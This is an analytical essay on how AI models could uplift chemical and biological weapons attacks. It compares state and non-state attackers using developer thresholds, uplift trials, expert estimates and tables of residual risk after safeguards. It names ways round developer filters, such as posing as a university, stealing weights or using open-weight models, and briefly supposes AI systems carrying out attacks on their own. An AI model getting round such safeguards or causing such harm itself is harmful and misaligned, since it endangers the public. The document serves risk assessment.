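In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with additional safeguards.

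The statement contradicts the idea that AI helps only amateurs. But it is not evidence that states would gain more than non-state actors, because "well-resourced" could describe a government laboratory, a rich cult or a private research team. Anthropic also did not estimate how much more likely a successful attack would become, or how many more people it might kill.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people make weapons that already exist. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to design one. The company judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September.

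An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the newer model probably falls short of CB-2. It criticized Anthropic for relying on few experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and for not having outsiders check the result. It also said that one automated test may have underestimated the model, because the human participants had two to ten times as many resources.

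Even a model that reached CB-2 might add little to a program like the Soviet one, which had its own scientists with rare expertise. It could matter more to a government that had money and buildings but few scientists of that kind. So s in the formula probably differs between countries, and nobody has measured it for any of them.

### Chemical weapons and biological weapons

Most of the evidence concerns biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of how AI affects people's or experts' assessments of dangerous work, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biological risks. Their own study is a useful exception because it tested chemical and biological planning in the same way.

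The study had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Those in the chemical and biological scenarios had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. They wrote plans from the viewpoint of a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people. Some had an AI model from the start, some had only the internet, and some began with the internet and revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

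| Result | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings at or above expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% |
| Estimated chance that an AI-assisted plan would cause the intended casualties | 11% | 2.6% |
| Material uplift under the study's rule | No | No |

The rule required a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological scenario met it. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans but did not improve the science. The percentages in the table describe plans written with AI, so the higher chemical figures alone do not show that AI made chemical attacks more likely to succeed.

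The contrast fits Danzig and colleagues' view that written instructions help chemists more than people growing bacteria. This could make chatbots more useful for chemical attacks than for biological ones. But a chatbot adds less if good instructions are already easy to find, which may be why the model gave expert-level chemical advice without improving the science in the plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study could not test the practical obstacles that stop most attackers.

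Other tests of chemical risk are cruder. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an uplift trial for biological weapons but measures chemical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The models it compares answered 58.6 to 78.2 percent of the questions correctly, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The report acknowledges that a high score does not prove an ability to make or use a chemical weapon.

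States are fairly likely to remain responsible for most deaths from chemical weapons, because a chatbot does not supply the factories, aircraft and power over victims that they have relied on. But AI could still increase the number of small poisonings and amateur attacks enough for non-state actors to cause most of the harm that AI adds.

The past is a worse guide for biological weapons. No state is confirmed to have deliberately killed anyone with them since 1945, which leaves no figure to use for S. If AI removed the obstacles that stopped past attackers, a single non-state attack could cause more deaths than the rest of the record. But the laboratory trial suggests that 2025 models left most of those obstacles in place.

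### Which actors do experts expect to cause a biological catastrophe?

The most specific breakdown comes from two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who study extreme risks. For biological catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity, the author's best guess is that about 80 percent of the risk comes from non-state actors (range 65 to 95 percent), about 15 percent from state weapons programs (5 to 25 percent) and about 5 percent from accidents by well-meaning scientists (1 to 10 percent). *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* adds that the breakdown would be fairly similar for any biological catastrophe with more than 100 million deaths.

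These figures almost reverse the historical shares, but the two are compatible because the forum estimate covers catastrophes far larger than any attack in the record. The author also expects non-state attackers to have substantial help from AI. The estimate therefore covers all future harm from such catastrophes, not just the harm that AI adds. It excludes attacks that AI systems might carry out on their own, which the author thinks could become the largest source of risk.

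The breakdown by actor does not depend on how likely such a catastrophe is. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that common estimates of the risk are too high could still think non-state actors account for most of it.

CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assigning percentages. CNAS considers states unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are imprecise and hard to control. Its most pressing AI-related concern is that new tools might soon help non-state actors obtain dangerous agents. This concern is about the harm AI could add, and CNAS thought in 2024 that AI had made only a marginal difference so far.

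CNAS also describes how AI could make states more willing to use biological weapons. If AI helped governments make weapons that affected only particular places or groups of people, they would worry less about infecting their own soldiers and citizens, a risk that has helped deter them in the past. CNAS calls such weapons speculative, but if they became possible, the increase in state harm could be much larger than the 5 percent in the example.

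Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Transformer gives the example of a disgruntled virology researcher, who would be a non-state actor with expert training. The experts' view is therefore compatible with expecting non-state actors to cause most of the harm, but it weakens the case that an untrained person with a chatbot is the main threat.

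It is unclear how many people already have the necessary skills and access. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two estimates of how many people in American universities could misuse viral genomes. One expert put the number at 6,000 to 10,000, and another at 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard the last technical steps are and whether other staff would notice someone working alone at night.

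The higher estimate assumes that only about a third of the technically capable researchers would work out the method unaided. If AI explained it to all of them, the number who knew it would roughly triple. That would be a large increase, but far smaller than giving the same ability to millions of untrained people. Having the ability also doesn't mean wanting to use it. As Transformer points out, the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, and attacks remain extremely rare.

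The laboratory practitioners Olvera interviewed were less worried about biological attacks in the near term. They noted that AI also makes bombs, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier, so it gives attackers no new reason to prefer biological weapons. This is a sensible objection to forecasts that consider only biology, but it applies mainly to people choosing the easiest way to achieve a limited goal. Someone who wanted to kill millions might not regard a bomb as a substitute.

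None of these breakdowns is precise enough to settle the argument from history. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have few ways to assign probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios or compare their importance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends assessing actors and scenarios separately because a safeguard that works against one may fail against another. That is better than applying one historical share to all of them.

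### Accidents in state programs

AI could also increase the harm from accidents in state programs, like the one at Sverdlovsk. The forum author thinks more than 80 percent of the risk from these programs comes from accidental or unauthorized releases. If so, the best guesses imply that such releases make up more than 12 percent of all catastrophic biological risk, and deliberate use by states less than 3 percent.

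AI might make such accidents more common by helping a government that lacked experts start a program it would not otherwise have attempted, or by letting an existing program test more agents in the same time. Inexperienced staff might also attempt work they could not do safely. CNAS warns that automated laboratories could fail in the same ways as other complex automated systems, and that competition between companies and countries could lead them to put speed ahead of safety. It considers these dangers particularly serious in China.

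AI could also prevent accidents, for example by detecting a missing filter. Governments might still hide accidents that did happen, as the Soviet Union did. No published trial has measured whether AI makes accidents more or less common.

A safety case about misuse can leave out accidents, because a laboratory worker who releases a pathogen by mistake is not an attacker and would not appear even on a developer's complete list of covered and excluded attackers. Someone who cites the historical record to argue that states are dangerous would be relying partly on accidents that the safety case does not address.

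### Which attackers do developers' safeguards cover?

Most developers' frameworks focus on people with limited skills or resources. Gupta and colleagues compared the wording of several. Amazon's refers to people who are not experts in the subject, and OpenAI's to novices. Google DeepMind's extends to actors with medium resources, which could include some organized groups.

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it calls the ASL-3 deployment standard, also focus mainly on attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An older version of the policy defined these attackers as people or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The accompanying security rules concerned model theft by non-state adversaries.

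Anthropic has also considered stronger attackers. An update to its earlier policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, and the CB-2 threshold also concerns what a well-resourced team could do. After the company became worried about such attackers in June 2026, it widened the safeguards on Fable 5. HLTH (2026), a health industry news site, reported that the new system would send many biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

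A developer that sets a threshold for state programs isn't necessarily claiming that its safeguards would withstand them. It can test whether its model would help a government even if it can't stop that government from using the model. An intelligence service could pose as an ordinary university, steal the model or use one its own country had built. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

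Safeguards still have some effect on states, even though states are excluded here. A filter that refuses a dangerous question from a student will also refuse it from a government scientist who asks in the same way. But governments have other options, so the benefit is smaller and much harder to estimate.

The earlier example shows how these choices affect the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. In the last row, novices are assumed to account for 30 of the 90 deaths that AI adds on the non-state side, and skilled people for the other 60.

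| What safeguards stop | Non-state deaths added | State deaths added | Total added | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 45 | 135 | 33% |
| 90% of non-state uplift | 9 | 45 | 54 | 83% |
| 90% of non-state uplift and a third of state uplift | 9 | 30 | 39 | 77% |
| 90% of uplift to novices only | 63 | 45 | 108 | 42% |

Safeguards that stop 90 percent of the non-state uplift and none of the state uplift prevent 81 of the 135 deaths added by AI, or 60 percent. States cause 45 of the remaining 54, or 83 percent, up from a third without the safeguards. States cause as many deaths as before, but their share rises because the safeguards prevent most of the non-state deaths.

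A developer could therefore be right to start with non-state attackers and still have a safety case that omits most of the residual risk. To support a claim that the model is safe overall, the developer would also need to estimate the harm from states. It could instead limit its claim to the attackers the safety case covers, but then it should not present the success of its safeguards as evidence that the remaining risk is small.

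Dividing attackers only into novices and states leaves out skilled individuals and groups. In the last row of the table, where safeguards work only against novices, these skilled attackers remain, so non-state actors still cause most of the residual risk. A framework that names only novices would not cover a scientist with the training and access that Bruce Ivins had.

The choice of baseline can also hide some of the harm AI adds. *Beam Model Technical Report* judges the model's contribution to biological weapons immaterial compared with what open-weight models already offer. That comparison is reasonable for assessing the release of one more model. But if every developer compares its model with those already available, each can correctly report that its own model adds almost nothing, while all the models together add a great deal compared with a world without AI.
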